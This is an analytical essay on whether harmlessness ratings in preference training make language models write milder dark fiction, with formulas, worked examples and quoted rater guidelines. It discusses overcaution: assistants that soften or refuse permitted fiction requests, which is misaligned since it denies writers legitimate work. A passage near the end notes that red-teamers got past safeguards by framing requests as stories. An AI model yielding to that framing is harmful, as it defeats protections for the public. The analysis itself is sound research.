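# Do harmlessness ratings teach language models an aversion to dark fiction?

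## The hypothesis and its rivals

Writers who ask AI chat assistants such as ChatGPT for dark fiction (fiction meant to disturb, through cruelty, violence, dread, moral corruption or an unrelieved bad ending) report that the assistants often agree but then write something milder than the writers wanted. One possible explanation is a stage of training in which people, or other models, compare two responses and judge which is less harmful. If they usually judged disturbing text to be the more harmful, the assistant could have learned to avoid it in general, even in stories that hurt nobody.

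A user might ask for a scene in which a torturer enjoys his work. The assistant may refuse. It may write the scene clumsily, with a torturer who snarls and gloats but is never convincing. Or it may write a competent scene in which his hands shake, he thinks of his daughter, and by the last paragraph he is sorry for what he has done. The refusal is a matter of permission (whether the assistant writes the scene at all), and the remorse is a matter of tone (how dark the scene is). Anyone who counted only refusals would record the remorseful scene as a success, even though it shows nearly the opposite of the enjoyment the user asked for.

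Published examples come close to this. *Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (2023) studied emerging writers working with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For one writer, the model wrote an alligator attack and then gave the alligator a look of sadness, as if it regretted what it had done. The writer had to ask for gators that were "unreadable and neutral". Another participant wanted a cynical story about a group of artist friends, but the model wrote about an exhibition that they all cherished, and the participant complained of a "very moralistic and optimistic outcome". The model also refused this participant's request for a sex scene. The researchers suspect safety training, but their evidence cannot show whether it was the cause, because they had no access to GPT-3.5's training data and did not retrain the model.

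The idea is a little older. For *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant* (2022), Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues gave 13 professional writers eight weeks with a text editor built on LaMDA, a Google model tuned on conversations that annotators had labelled as safe and sensible. One of the writers, the poet Michelle Taransky, found the software "very reluctant to generate people doing mean things", and the researchers connected her remark to that tuning. Although this is one person's impression of one model, it includes both the mildness that the hypothesis describes and the safety labels that supposedly caused it.

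### How an assistant is made

An assistant begins as a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A base model will continue a crime novel or a forum post, but it does not reliably do what a user tells it to. The later stages that turn it into an assistant are called post-training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the post-training that OpenAI used to turn its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

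OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings, called preference labels, to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single score. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm adjusted the assistant to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A KL penalty, whose strength is written β, limited how far the assistant could move from its SFT starting point. Without such a limit, the assistant can exploit quirks of the reward model instead of writing better answers.

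Developers have since changed how they train assistants. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied fiction using the openly released OLMo 32B models, which went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR.

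Little of this is about fiction, but InstructGPT used one reward model for every kind of prompt, so the same network scored both summaries and stories. A habit that raters rewarded on one kind of prompt could therefore turn up in responses to another.

### What "harmless" adds to "helpful"

Ouyang and colleagues adopted a three-part standard for assistants. A helpful model helps users with their task, an honest one does not fabricate or mislead, and a harmless one causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. Helpfulness is easy to apply to the torturer scene because the user asked for a man who enjoys his work, so the scene should have one. Harmlessness is harder to apply because the victim does not exist, and though the scene might upset a reader, this reader asked for it. But when the contractors assessed OpenAI's finished models for potential harm, they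 recorded, among other things, whether an output contained sexual or violent content, and a good torture scene is violent almost by definition.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for assistance and chose the better of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful reply. Each of these choices also identifies the less harmful of the two replies, which is the judgement a harmlessness label records. The core dataset contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons.

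The researchers mostly left the meaning of "harmful" to the crowdworkers' intuition. Their own examples were help with a bank robbery and toxic language, both quite unlike a short story. They also found that the two aims conflict. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of label did much worse than chance on the other, often giving the higher score to the reply that the other set of workers had marked down. Training on a mixture of the two fixed much of this. But the two labels are likely to conflict on the torturer scene, and it would take a test to find out how a model trained on the mixture scores such a case.

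The separation makes it possible to train a model on helpfulness data alone. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper that replaced human harmlessness labels with labels from an AI model, distinguished such "helpful" models from models trained on both kinds of data. A matched pair of these models is close to what a direct test of the hypothesis needs, because only one of the two was trained on harmlessness labels.

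### Four explanations

The simplest account is an explicit policy on what the model may write, which appears as refusals or stated limits. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, bars any use of them to facilitate severe harms such as acts of violence, but that rule concerns real violence. The provision relevant to fiction is softer. According to the blogger thezvi's summary of an earlier version, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, erotica and gore count as sensitive content, which the model may produce in appropriate contexts. Neither provision requires a fictional torturer to have a conscience. A filter outside the model can also enforce a rule. *Static Vs. Agentic Game Master AI for Facilitating Solo Role-Playing Experiences* (2025) reports that the content filters on OpenAI's service interrupted play during tests of a fantasy game built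 on the company's models, particularly in combat. To a player, a scene blocked by a filter looks the same as one the model declined to write.

Lost capacity is the claim that the model cannot write the material well under any prompt or sampling method. The clumsy torturer suggests this, and *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) also found that models asked to play scheming villains often fall back on open aggression. But a bad scene is weak evidence of inability, since a model can write badly by default and much better when pushed. Some evidence also suggests that preference training tends to hide abilities without destroying them. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined language models before and after DPO had stopped them producing toxic text, and found that they still had the capability. Training had added an offset that bypassed it, and the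 researchers could easily undo the effect. The study tested toxic text rather than dark fiction, but its result makes lost capacity a less natural first guess.

Learned aversion is the behavioural half of the hypothesis. A model has a learned aversion to dark material if training has made such material less likely or milder in its output, by degrees and while the model still complies with the request. The term describes only behaviour and doesn't imply that the model dislikes cruelty or feels anything about the torturer. In his scene, an aversion would mean that training has made continuations in which he hums while he works less likely and those in which he hesitates more likely.

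The last rival is general flattening, a loss of variety and intensity after post-training in all stories, dark or not. On this account, the torturer turns remorseful because remorse is the expected development, and all the model's stories drift toward the expected. Li and colleagues compared OLMo's continuations of human stories at each stage of training and found more even pacing, a narrower range of styles and more emotionally neutral sentences as training went on. Some of the blandness may not come from preference labels. The writers in Ippolito and colleagues' study also complained of a dull "default" voice, and the researchers pointed to the model being best at ordinary internet prose and to the unsophisticated examples in their own prompts.

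### What each explanation predicts

The four accounts agree that the torturer scene will disappoint. They come apart when the request changes.

| | Explicit rule | Lost capacity | Learned aversion | General flattening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | Usually a refusal or a stated limit | Compliance, badly executed | Compliance, milder than the request | Compliance, blander than the request |
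| Shape of the boundary | Sharp, at the line the policy draws | Follows the skill required | Graded: the darker the request, the larger the shortfall | No boundary specific to dark material |
| Spread to material that no policy forbids | Little | Only where the same skill is missing | Yes, to petty cruelty, dread and bleak endings | Yes, and to cheerful material as well |
| Recovery under a strong prompt | Full if the prompt meets the policy's conditions, otherwise little | None | Partial or large | Partial |
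| Joyful intensity | Unchanged | Unchanged, unless the lost skill is a general one | Falls less than dark intensity | Falls about as much as dark intensity |

The best way to tell an aversion from flattening is to compare how the model writes joy in dark and harmless characters. Suppose the same user also asks for a baker who takes extreme delight in his bread. If the model writes the baker's delight at full strength but not the torturer's, flattening alone cannot explain the difference. If it makes both men only mildly content, there is little left for an aversion to explain.

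The existing data do not fit neatly with either a flattening of every emotion or an aversion to everything gloomy. In Li and colleagues' stories, the shares of sentences expressing conflict and expressing surprise or curiosity fell sharply over post-training, while sadness and warmth held comparatively steady after SFT. A general flattening should have reduced warmth too, and an aversion to gloom should have reduced sadness but not surprise. The aversion may instead be to harm, though this is a guess. For example, a torturer who weeps over his victim makes a scene sadder but less cruel. Li and colleagues say they cannot identify the cause, and the mechanisms they think compatible with their results include annotators who favour conventional prose and instruction data whose businesslike style carries over into stories.

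Prompting can rule out lost capacity more easily than it can confirm it. If any prompt produces a convincing fictional torturer, the model still has the ability to write one. Repeated failure doesn't prove the ability is gone, because an untried prompt might work. Success alone is also little evidence for an aversion over flattening, since a detailed prompt should help with both.

A written policy also need not produce a sharp line between compliance and refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method, used for OpenAI's GPT-5, in which the model reasons over written policies and the reward penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity while still rewarding help. The aim is to replace flat refusals with partial answers that leave out the dangerous portion. The method deals with requests such as dual-use technical questions, whose answers can serve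 good or bad ends. If a similar method governed fiction, a model following an explicit policy would write the requested scenes but soften them somewhat, more so for darker material, which would look much like an aversion. A better sign of an aversion is softening that spreads to things no policy mentions, such as a mean remark at dinner or a marriage that fails.

All four explanations can be true at once, and users seem to encounter the effects of several together. The comedians in *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), who wrote with chatbots in 2023, described both refusals and blandness. One said a chatbot stopped writing dark jokes for him, apparently because it took his material as a sign of suicidal intent. Six called the output bland or generic, and one of the six said that no amount of prompting fixed it. One explanation can also lead to another. For example, a company may write a policy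 that raters apply to pairs of responses, and their choices may teach the model a tendency much broader than the policy.

### The causal chain

The full hypothesis is that language models write mild dark fiction and that harmlessness labels cause this. The causal claim is true only if five things happen in order.

1. Instructions: the guidance that labellers receive, or their own understanding of "harmful" where guidance is thin, has to count a disturbing scene as worse than a mild one.
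2. Labels: the labellers have to choose that way in practice, and the data must contain fiction or something near enough to it. Thousands of comparisons about robbery and insults might include no stories at all.
3. Reward model: it has to give dark fiction a lower score for being dark. A reward model that had learned to penalise only usable criminal advice would leave the torturer alone.
4. Trained model: training has to move the assistant toward the milder version, against the pull of the KL penalty and against whatever reward it earns for giving users what they asked for. Under DPO this happens straight from the labels, without a separate reward model.
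5. Finished text: the shift has to be large enough for a reader to notice after the user's prompt, the developer's standing instructions and the sampling method have all had their effect.

No known study examines all five links for dark fiction, and evidence for one link may offer little support for the links next to it. For example, raters might mark down cruelty, but their labels might then have little effect on training. A finished model might also write gentle torturers for a reason unrelated to harm.

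The most likely such reason is in the other half of the training data. A contractor who writes example stories for SFT may write pleasant ones because a stranger at a company will read them. A rater asked only which reply is more helpful may prefer the scene with the remorse because it has an arc, while the other scene only shows a man enjoying himself. Either would give the model a real aversion to dark fiction, with every sign in the table above, without any contribution from harmlessness labels.

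## Theory: how a preference label can change tone without a refusal

A preference label records which of two responses a rater chose but not why, so training has the same effect whatever the reason. The equations behind that training show how a modest preference for milder text can make an assistant's stories much milder while it still accepts every request. They are also consistent with the change having causes unrelated to harm.

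### From choices to scores

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that is decades older than language models. It assumes that each response has a score and that a rater's choice between responses A and B depends on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score, or reward, and exp is the exponential function. The right-hand side is the logistic function, written σ, of the gap. With no gap, raters are predicted to choose A half the time. This rises to 62% for a gap of 0.5, 73% for a gap of 1, and 95% for a gap of 3. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these percentages fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

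Only the gap between rewards matters, so scoring a dark scene −1 and a mild one 0 is equivalent to scoring them 9 and 10. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO, proves more generally that any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt affects neither the predicted choices nor the behaviour that training aims for. A reward model could therefore give every answer to a torture request a very low score because the request itself is alarming, without making the assistant's torture scenes any milder. Tone changes only if dark and mild answers to the same request get different scores.

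### From scores to a milder scene

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to earn a high reward, minus the KL penalty for moving away from its starting point. This problem has an exact ideal solution:

π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In this formula, x is the prompt and y is a response. π_old(y | x) is the probability that the starting model answers x with y, and π_new(y | x) is the probability after ideal training. β is the strength of the KL penalty, and Z(x) is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as a way of updating a belief, in which the starting model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and β determines how much the evidence counts. They point out that without the penalty, the ideal model would always produce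 the single highest-scoring response.

Suppose the starting model answers the request for a torture scene with a mild version 30% of the time, a medium one 40% of the time and a dark one 30% of the time. Their rewards are 0, −0.5 and −1, so raters would choose mild over dark about 73% of the time. The formula then gives these shares:

| Version | Reward | Before training | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
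|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0 | 30% | 61.5% | 99.1% |
| Medium | −0.5 | 40% | 30.2% | 0.9% |
| Dark | −1 | 30% | 8.3% | 0.0045% |

The assistant always writes the scene in every column. Training doesn't necessarily favour refusals either. If refusals had started at 1% of responses and raters had disliked them as much as the dark version, training would have reduced both shares by the same factor.

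The preference behind these numbers is not strong. Two raters who each independently chose mild over dark 73% of the time would agree on only about 61% of such pairs. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors whose labels trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so agreement in this example is lower than the average in their data.

The effect is large because it grows exponentially with the reward gap. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that ideal training multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(reward gap/β). If two responses start out equally likely and β is 0.001, a reward gap of just 0.1 makes the higher-scoring one more than 10^43 times as likely. The paper describes that β as common, and Bai and colleagues used it for Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant,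 so both values of β in the table are conservative. The formula also implies that if the reward model scores mild and dark scenes equally, ideal training leaves their odds unchanged, whatever the value of β.

A forceful prompt can partly offset this effect. Suppose the user insists on cruelty so firmly that the starting model would write the dark version 90% of the time, the medium one 9% and the mild one 1%. With the same rewards, the dark version still has a 74% probability at β = 0.5, but at β = 0.1 the mild version has a 94% probability. This calculation gives the assistant no credit for doing as the user asked. A full point of credit would cancel the penalty, but 0.6 points would leave a gap of 0.4, which would still cut the odds of dark against mild by a factor of about 55 at β = 0.1. When β is this low, a penalty on darkness therefore doesn't have to exceed the credit for helpfulness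 by much to change the tone.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an early example of labels setting the tone of stories in this way. It showed people an excerpt from a book and four possible continuations, and asked them to pick the most "positive and happy" one. Training on about 5,000 of these judgements worked about as well as training on 20,000. Because the raters were told to reward cheerfulness, the experiment shows only that a preference for cheerful fiction would be easy to train in, not that people who judge harm have such a preference.

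### One label, every word

DPO aims for the same ideal solution. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around, so that a response's reward becomes β × log(π_new / π_old), plus a term that depends only on the prompt and drops out. In other words, a response counts as highly rewarded if training has made it more likely than it was at the start. Each training step then changes the model's weights in this direction:

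β × σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(preferred)) × [∇ log π(preferred) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

The symbol r̂ is the reward just described, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that most quickly raises the probability of a text. The term in brackets therefore makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor in front sets the size of the step. It starts at one half for every pair, shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly, and grows if the model ranks it incorrectly.

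A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in turn, and the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Pushing down a response therefore pushes down every term in that sum. Suppose the rejected scene reads "He tightened the strap, then hummed and reached for another", and the preferred one reads "He tightened the strap, then hesitated and looked away". The upward push on the preferred scene and the downward push on the rejected one cancel through "then", where the texts are identical. After that, the training step lowers the probability of "hummed", but also of "and", "reached", "for", "another" and everything that follows in that context. If the rater objected to a single sentence on the second page, the good prose around it is pushed down too. InstructGPT's reward model was no more precise, since it gave one score to a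 whole response.

When DPO makes the rejected text less likely, it is hard to predict which responses will become more likely, because every update changes the same shared weights. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports that DPO often makes the preferred response less likely too, and can shift probability to responses with the opposite meaning. In one experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The paper traces the effect to pairs of responses with similar internal representations in the model, and two versions of one torture scene may well be such a pair. If so, DPO could fail to make the model's writing milder, or even make it darker.

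Preference training can also produce a pattern called squeezing. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), training against rejected responses lowered the probability of preferred and rejected text together over time. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), the lost probability shifts to whatever output was already most likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) limits the problem to cases where the rejected text was already very unlikely, and many other rejected responses remain useful for training. If earlier training had already made cruelty rare, further labels against it might mainly reinforce the scene the model already tends to write, which would look like flattening even though the labels were about harm.

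### How darkness can stand in for harm

Harmlessness ratings could change how a model writes dark fiction even if few raters ever saw a torture scene. In harmlessness data, the reply rated worse often contains usable help with something dangerous, and it may also be full of violent or frightening language. A reward model trained on such pairs gets no direct information about which of the two the raters objected to.

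Suppose a toy reward model scores each reply as −(a × harm + b × darkness), where harm and darkness are each 1 if present and 0 if absent. In every training pair, one reply has both properties and the other has neither, and raters choose the clean one nine times out of ten. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a + b must then be about 2.2, but any split between them fits the labels equally well. If both weights start at zero, each training step changes them equally, so both end up at about 1.1. A torture scene in a story has darkness but no harm, so its reward is −1.1. That is slightly worse than the dark version's reward in the worked example, even though none of the toy model's raters judged a story.

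Researchers call a feature like darkness in this example a shortcut, because it predicts the labels but isn't what they are meant to measure. Only pairs that separate darkness from harm can remove the shortcut, such as a grim but harmless story paired with a tame one, or polite instructions for a robbery paired with an angry refusal to give them. If the better reply in most pairs is a refusal, the reward model may instead learn to score refusals higher, which would make the assistant refuse more often without softening the scenes it does write. Pairs in which both replies comply but one is more lurid are more likely to change the assistant's tone.

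The toy model probably overstates the danger. A real reward model usually starts as a language model trained on many novels, so it may distinguish a story from instructions for violence without much help from the labels. But reward models can also amplify weak patterns in their training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests for this by adding a stylistic feature to responses and comparing how closely the reward model's choices and people's choices follow it. If the model's choices follow the feature more closely than people's do, the model may have turned a weak pattern into a strong preference. The same test would work equally well for a dark tone.

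How far the penalty reaches depends on whether it takes the prompt into account. A context-free penalty has the form

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) − b × darkness(y)

and applies to a murder in a novel as it would to a threat in an email. A penalty that depends on the fictional frame has the form

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) − b × darkness(y) × (1 − fiction(x))

where fiction(x) is 1 if the prompt asks for a story and 0 otherwise. It vanishes when the user wants fiction. Because reward models see the prompt, they can learn either form, or something in between. But if the training data contain no dark stories that raters liked, both forms fit the labels equally well. The learned-aversion hypothesis needs a penalty that is at least partly context-free. How large b is in real reward models is a matter for measurement.

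A similar question arises for DPO, since its labels have to change what the model writes for prompts unlike those in the data. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examined the two halves of the DPO update separately. Late in training, the half that makes rejected responses less likely shaped the model's behaviour outside its training distribution, but had no clear effect of this kind within it. This makes it more plausible that labels about insults and robberies could affect a story, although the study did not include fiction.

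### How much darkness survives

In the ideal solution, no response's probability falls to zero, because an exponential is never zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states this formally for a starting model that gives every option some probability. This suggests that a learned aversion should leave the model able to write the scene, which fits the earlier finding that DPO bypassed a model's toxic abilities without removing them.

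But a probability above zero can still be too small to be useful to a writer. At β = 0.1, the dark version in the example appears about once in 22,000 attempts, and a user would need roughly 15,000 tries for an even chance of seeing it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that the probabilities of whole texts can be nonzero and still astronomically small. Common sampling settings can reduce the chance to zero. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most likely options whose combined probability reaches a set threshold, often 95%, and discards the rest. If the choice between mild and dark came down to a single word with these probabilities, the mild word alone would pass 95% and the dark one could never appear.

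Real training doesn't compute the ideal solution either. It learns only from responses that the current model produces. Once the dark version is this rare, a run the size of InstructGPT's, on prompts of every kind, would probably never produce one, so the model couldn't learn that a particular user would have welcomed it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between training that aims at the wrong distribution and training that fails to reach the one it aims at. Both problems could apply here. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when β is small and the network cannot represent the ideal distribution, training tends toward a much narrower one. This is a qualitative prediction about training with right-or-wrong rewards. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing reward itself creates the pressure to narrow,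 and that the KL penalty only pushes back against it.

If developers stop training early, a model may also keep far more of its original mix of dark and mild versions than the formula predicts. With β = 0.001, the formula reduces the odds of the dark version against the mild one to about 1 in 10^434, but real training moves a model away from its starting point gradually. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change well but its size poorly.

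### Milder without any preference labels

All of this assumes that the starting model wrote dark scenes, but SFT may already have made them rarer. SFT raises the probability of the example answers, and because probabilities add up to one, other answers become less likely. If the example stories for such requests were 60% mild, 35% medium and 5% dark, a model that imitated them perfectly would write in those proportions, without anyone having compared two responses or thought about harm. The examples could still reflect harmlessness labels indirectly if an assistant already trained on such labels had written them.

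*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives a reason to suspect that SFT contributes to the change in tone. SFT has to spread the model's probability over everything in the examples, which can pull the model away from its earlier behavior. Reinforcement learning needs only to find some high-reward region and can leave other abilities intact. Fine-tuning on pleasant examples might therefore suppress the base model's darker voices more than training with the reward model does.

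Measurements of predictability in stories are consistent with this. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had two families of open models write very short stories at each stage of training, and used the other family's base model to measure how predictable the text was. Compared with the base model's stories, Zephyr's were 24.9% less surprising per token after SFT and 24.0% less surprising after DPO. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. In both families, the whole drop came before the preference stage. A predictable horror story may still be horrible, though, so the drop doesn't show that the stories became milder.

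However, SFT does not have to narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that the direction of the change depends on the model and the dataset. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two sibling models with the same sequence of stages. One lost most of its diversity at SFT and the other at DPO, and the paper suggests that the breadth of the SFT data explains the difference. So the SFT examples matter more than imitation itself, and a varied set that includes some good dark stories might do no damage.

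### A taste for the familiar

Preference labels can also make fiction blander when the raters have nothing against darkness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour text that feels familiar and is easy to process, a tendency they call typicality bias. They measure familiarity by the log-probability of a response under a base model, and write the reward as

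r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log π_old(y | x)

where r_true is the real usefulness of the response and α is the strength of the bias (they also include a noise term, which cancels). Putting this into the formula for the ideal solution gives

π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". For any positive α, γ is greater than 1, so raising probabilities to the power γ makes common responses more common and rare ones rarer. In creative writing, where many responses are about equally good, the more familiar ones therefore become more likely.

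Applied to the torture scene, this predicts a shift towards whichever version the model already favoured. Suppose the model again starts at 30% mild, 40% medium and 30% dark, all three versions are equally useful, and γ is 5. The medium version rises to 68%, and the mild and dark versions both fall to 16%. Training has made both extremes less likely without favouring either one. But if the starting model already leaned mild, at 45%, 35% and 20%, perhaps because of its SFT examples, the same γ gives the mild version 77% and the dark version 1%. This result looks just like an aversion to dark fiction, even though the raters only preferred familiar text.

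The evidence for the bias comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* compared 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings and found that the more familiar response got the higher helpfulness rating more often. Its estimates for α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure familiarity. Moving from one standard deviation below average familiarity to one above raised a response's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points. That effect is sizeable, but some of it may reflect good judgement, since a clear, well-organised answer may be both more predictable and more helpful than an equally correct alternative. The estimates also use average log-probability per token, while the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the whole response, so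 putting 0.57 into the formula would not give a valid prediction of how much a model should flatten.

AI-made labels may carry a similar bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that models acting as judges favoured responses to which they assigned a higher probability. This statistically accounted for 61% of their preference for text from their own model family, though the paper does not establish whether predictability is the cause. Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign that post-training strengthens a preference for predictable text. When judges were asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge's estimated shift toward the more predictable one reached one percentage point, although the data could not exclude a shift of up to 2.7 points on an average pair. If AI labellers do prefer predictable stories, most of that preference may come from pretraining.

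In ordinary stories, the familiar choice is often also the mild one, so typicality bias and a learned aversion to darkness are hard to separate. They predict different results in genres where darkness is the convention. Noir readers expect a detective story to end badly, for example with a betrayal in the last chapter. Typicality bias should preserve such endings or make them more common, whereas a learned aversion should soften them.

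## Written instructions: what raters are told about fiction

The first link in the causal chain is the guidance that developers give to the people who compare responses. None of the best-known published guidelines instructs these raters to rank disturbing stories below gentle ones. Most leave raters free to do so, but OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT give them a reason not to.

### Depicting, endorsing and enabling

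A story depicts cruelty if it shows somebody being cruel, endorses cruelty if it presents the cruelty as good, and enables cruelty if it gives the reader practical help in being cruel. The scene with the torturer who enjoys his work depicts cruelty but doesn't enable it unless the scene includes working instructions. Whether the scene endorses cruelty is harder to decide, because the torturer approves of what he does, and a scene told from his point of view may include nobody who disagrees.

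A rater with a rule against glorifying violence therefore has to guess whether the story is meant to endorse the torturer's pleasure. The version in which his hands shake removes that doubt. So a rule that forbids only endorsement can still lead raters to favour the milder scene, because remorse is the easiest way to show that a story isn't meant to endorse violence.

A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-3: Content policy on fantasy violence*, has a small example of this slippage. A user who had run into content warnings while writing fiction with GPT-3 quoted the policy's ban on "content that promotes or glorifies violence or celebrates the suffering or humiliation of others" and asked whether it covered a knight slaying a dragon or an anti-hero blowing up an evil robot. A reply said that the policy applied to all types of violence and suggested replacing "blowing up" with "triumphs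 over".

The advice is about word choice, although the quoted policy is about endorsement. If anything, "triumphs over" celebrates the robot's destruction more than "blowing up" does. Nothing in the reply identifies its writer as an OpenAI employee, so it is evidence of how one person on the forum understood the policy, not of how the company applied it. The policy was also a rule for users, not raters, but raters also have to apply general rules to particular cases, and they could easily judge vocabulary instead of endorsement too.

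### OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues published excerpts from the instructions they gave their contractors. The examples of harmless behaviour include not promoting violence and "Not writing sexual or violent content if it's not asked for". A user who requests a torture scene has asked for violent content, so a contractor who followed the text closely had no reason to mark the scene down for being violent. If the user had asked only for a story set in a prison, the same scene would have counted as unrequested violence.

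The contractors were also told that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness for most tasks. But they were to prefer a much more helpful output if it was only slightly less harmless and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. If two outputs were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, they were to rate as worse the one more likely to harm the people the task would most affect in the real world. A scene in a novel affects hardly anyone in the real world, so these rules mostly favour the writer who asked for it.

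The advice for borderline cases could work against writers of dark fiction. The advice was to consider which output the contractor would rather receive from "a customer assistant" who was trying to help them. Few people imagine a customer assistant writing a convincing sadist, so a contractor who took this seriously might prefer the gentler scene because it suited the assistant, even if they didn't think the darker one was harmful.

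All these rules come from the instructions for OpenAI's final evaluations of its models. When contractors labelled the training data, OpenAI had them prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. Those labels trained the reward model, so InstructGPT fits the hypothesis poorly. OpenAI revised the instructions during the project, though, so the clause about requested violence may not have applied throughout.

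Other parts of the project could have encouraged mildness. When OpenAI selected contractors, it tested how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive, with a soft cutoff of 75%. Sensitive text meant anything that could elicit strong negative feelings, whether toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political. Nearly all dark fiction fits this definition, since it is meant to disturb. The test favoured people who readily noticed such material, though flagging a text as sensitive does not mean ranking it low.

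Contractors also filled in a form about each output before ranking the set. One item asked whether the output "encourages or fails to discourage" violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm. A scene in which the torturer hums while he works, and nobody objects, arguably fails to discourage violence. The remorseful version would pass. The form was separate from the ranking, and its items changed over time, so this question may have had no effect on the labels. But ticking that box for one scene could have influenced how a contractor then ranked it against the other.

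OpenAI had earlier asked contractors whether an output was potentially harmful. It stopped because the question required too much speculation about how people would use the text, and instead asked about more specific features, including violent content. Raters can recognise violence in a text more reliably than they can predict its consequences. But this makes dark content a proxy for harm on the rating form itself, so the two are conflated before any reward model is involved.

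A second set of instructions covered RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, some rude or explicitly violent. OpenAI's models had to continue each one in a "respectful, plausible, and non-toxic manner". Contractors scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 2 and its plausibility from 1 to 7, and then ranked the continuations. They were told to rank the less toxic of two plausible continuations higher, even if the other was slightly more plausible.

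Suppose the opening came from a novel in which a guard insults a prisoner. The most believable continuation might be another insult, but a contractor following this rule would rank a politer line first. The instructions defined toxic as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and made no exception for a character's speech. Contractors also recorded whether a continuation was more toxic than they would expect from its opening, but the ranking rule did not use this. OpenAI used these instructions to test its models, so they are not evidence of how InstructGPT learned to write. They show that a developer could ask raters to favor milder continuations over ones more faithful to the opening without mentioning fiction.

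### Guidance that leaves more to taste

The Anthropic crowdworkers in Bai and colleagues' study relied on little more than their own intuition. If a reply contained a cruel character, the worker had to decide alone whether the cruelty made it harmful. Their task may also have influenced that decision, since a worker who asked for a torture scene to provoke the model would probably have counted a vivid one as a success. OpenAI has since linked underspecified instructions to a judgemental style in a model's replies.

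*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the more detailed guidance Meta gave for its Llama 2 models. Annotators who wrote example answers were to avoid promoting or enabling crime and dangerous behaviour. The ban on sexually explicit content and on abusive behaviour towards the user or other people also covered answers that merely contained it. An answer could therefore depict a crime, but perhaps not abuse. The torturer's treatment of his victim is both, so whether an answer could depict it depends on whether a fictional victim counts as one of the "other people".

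Meta also reports that its red-teamers could get around safety training by asking for songs, stories and poems, which reliably drew out content the model otherwise withheld. It is reasonable to worry that fiction can enable harm, since a character can recite a working bomb recipe. But a rater who has learned to see stories as disguises may also become suspicious of stories that aren't disguising anything.

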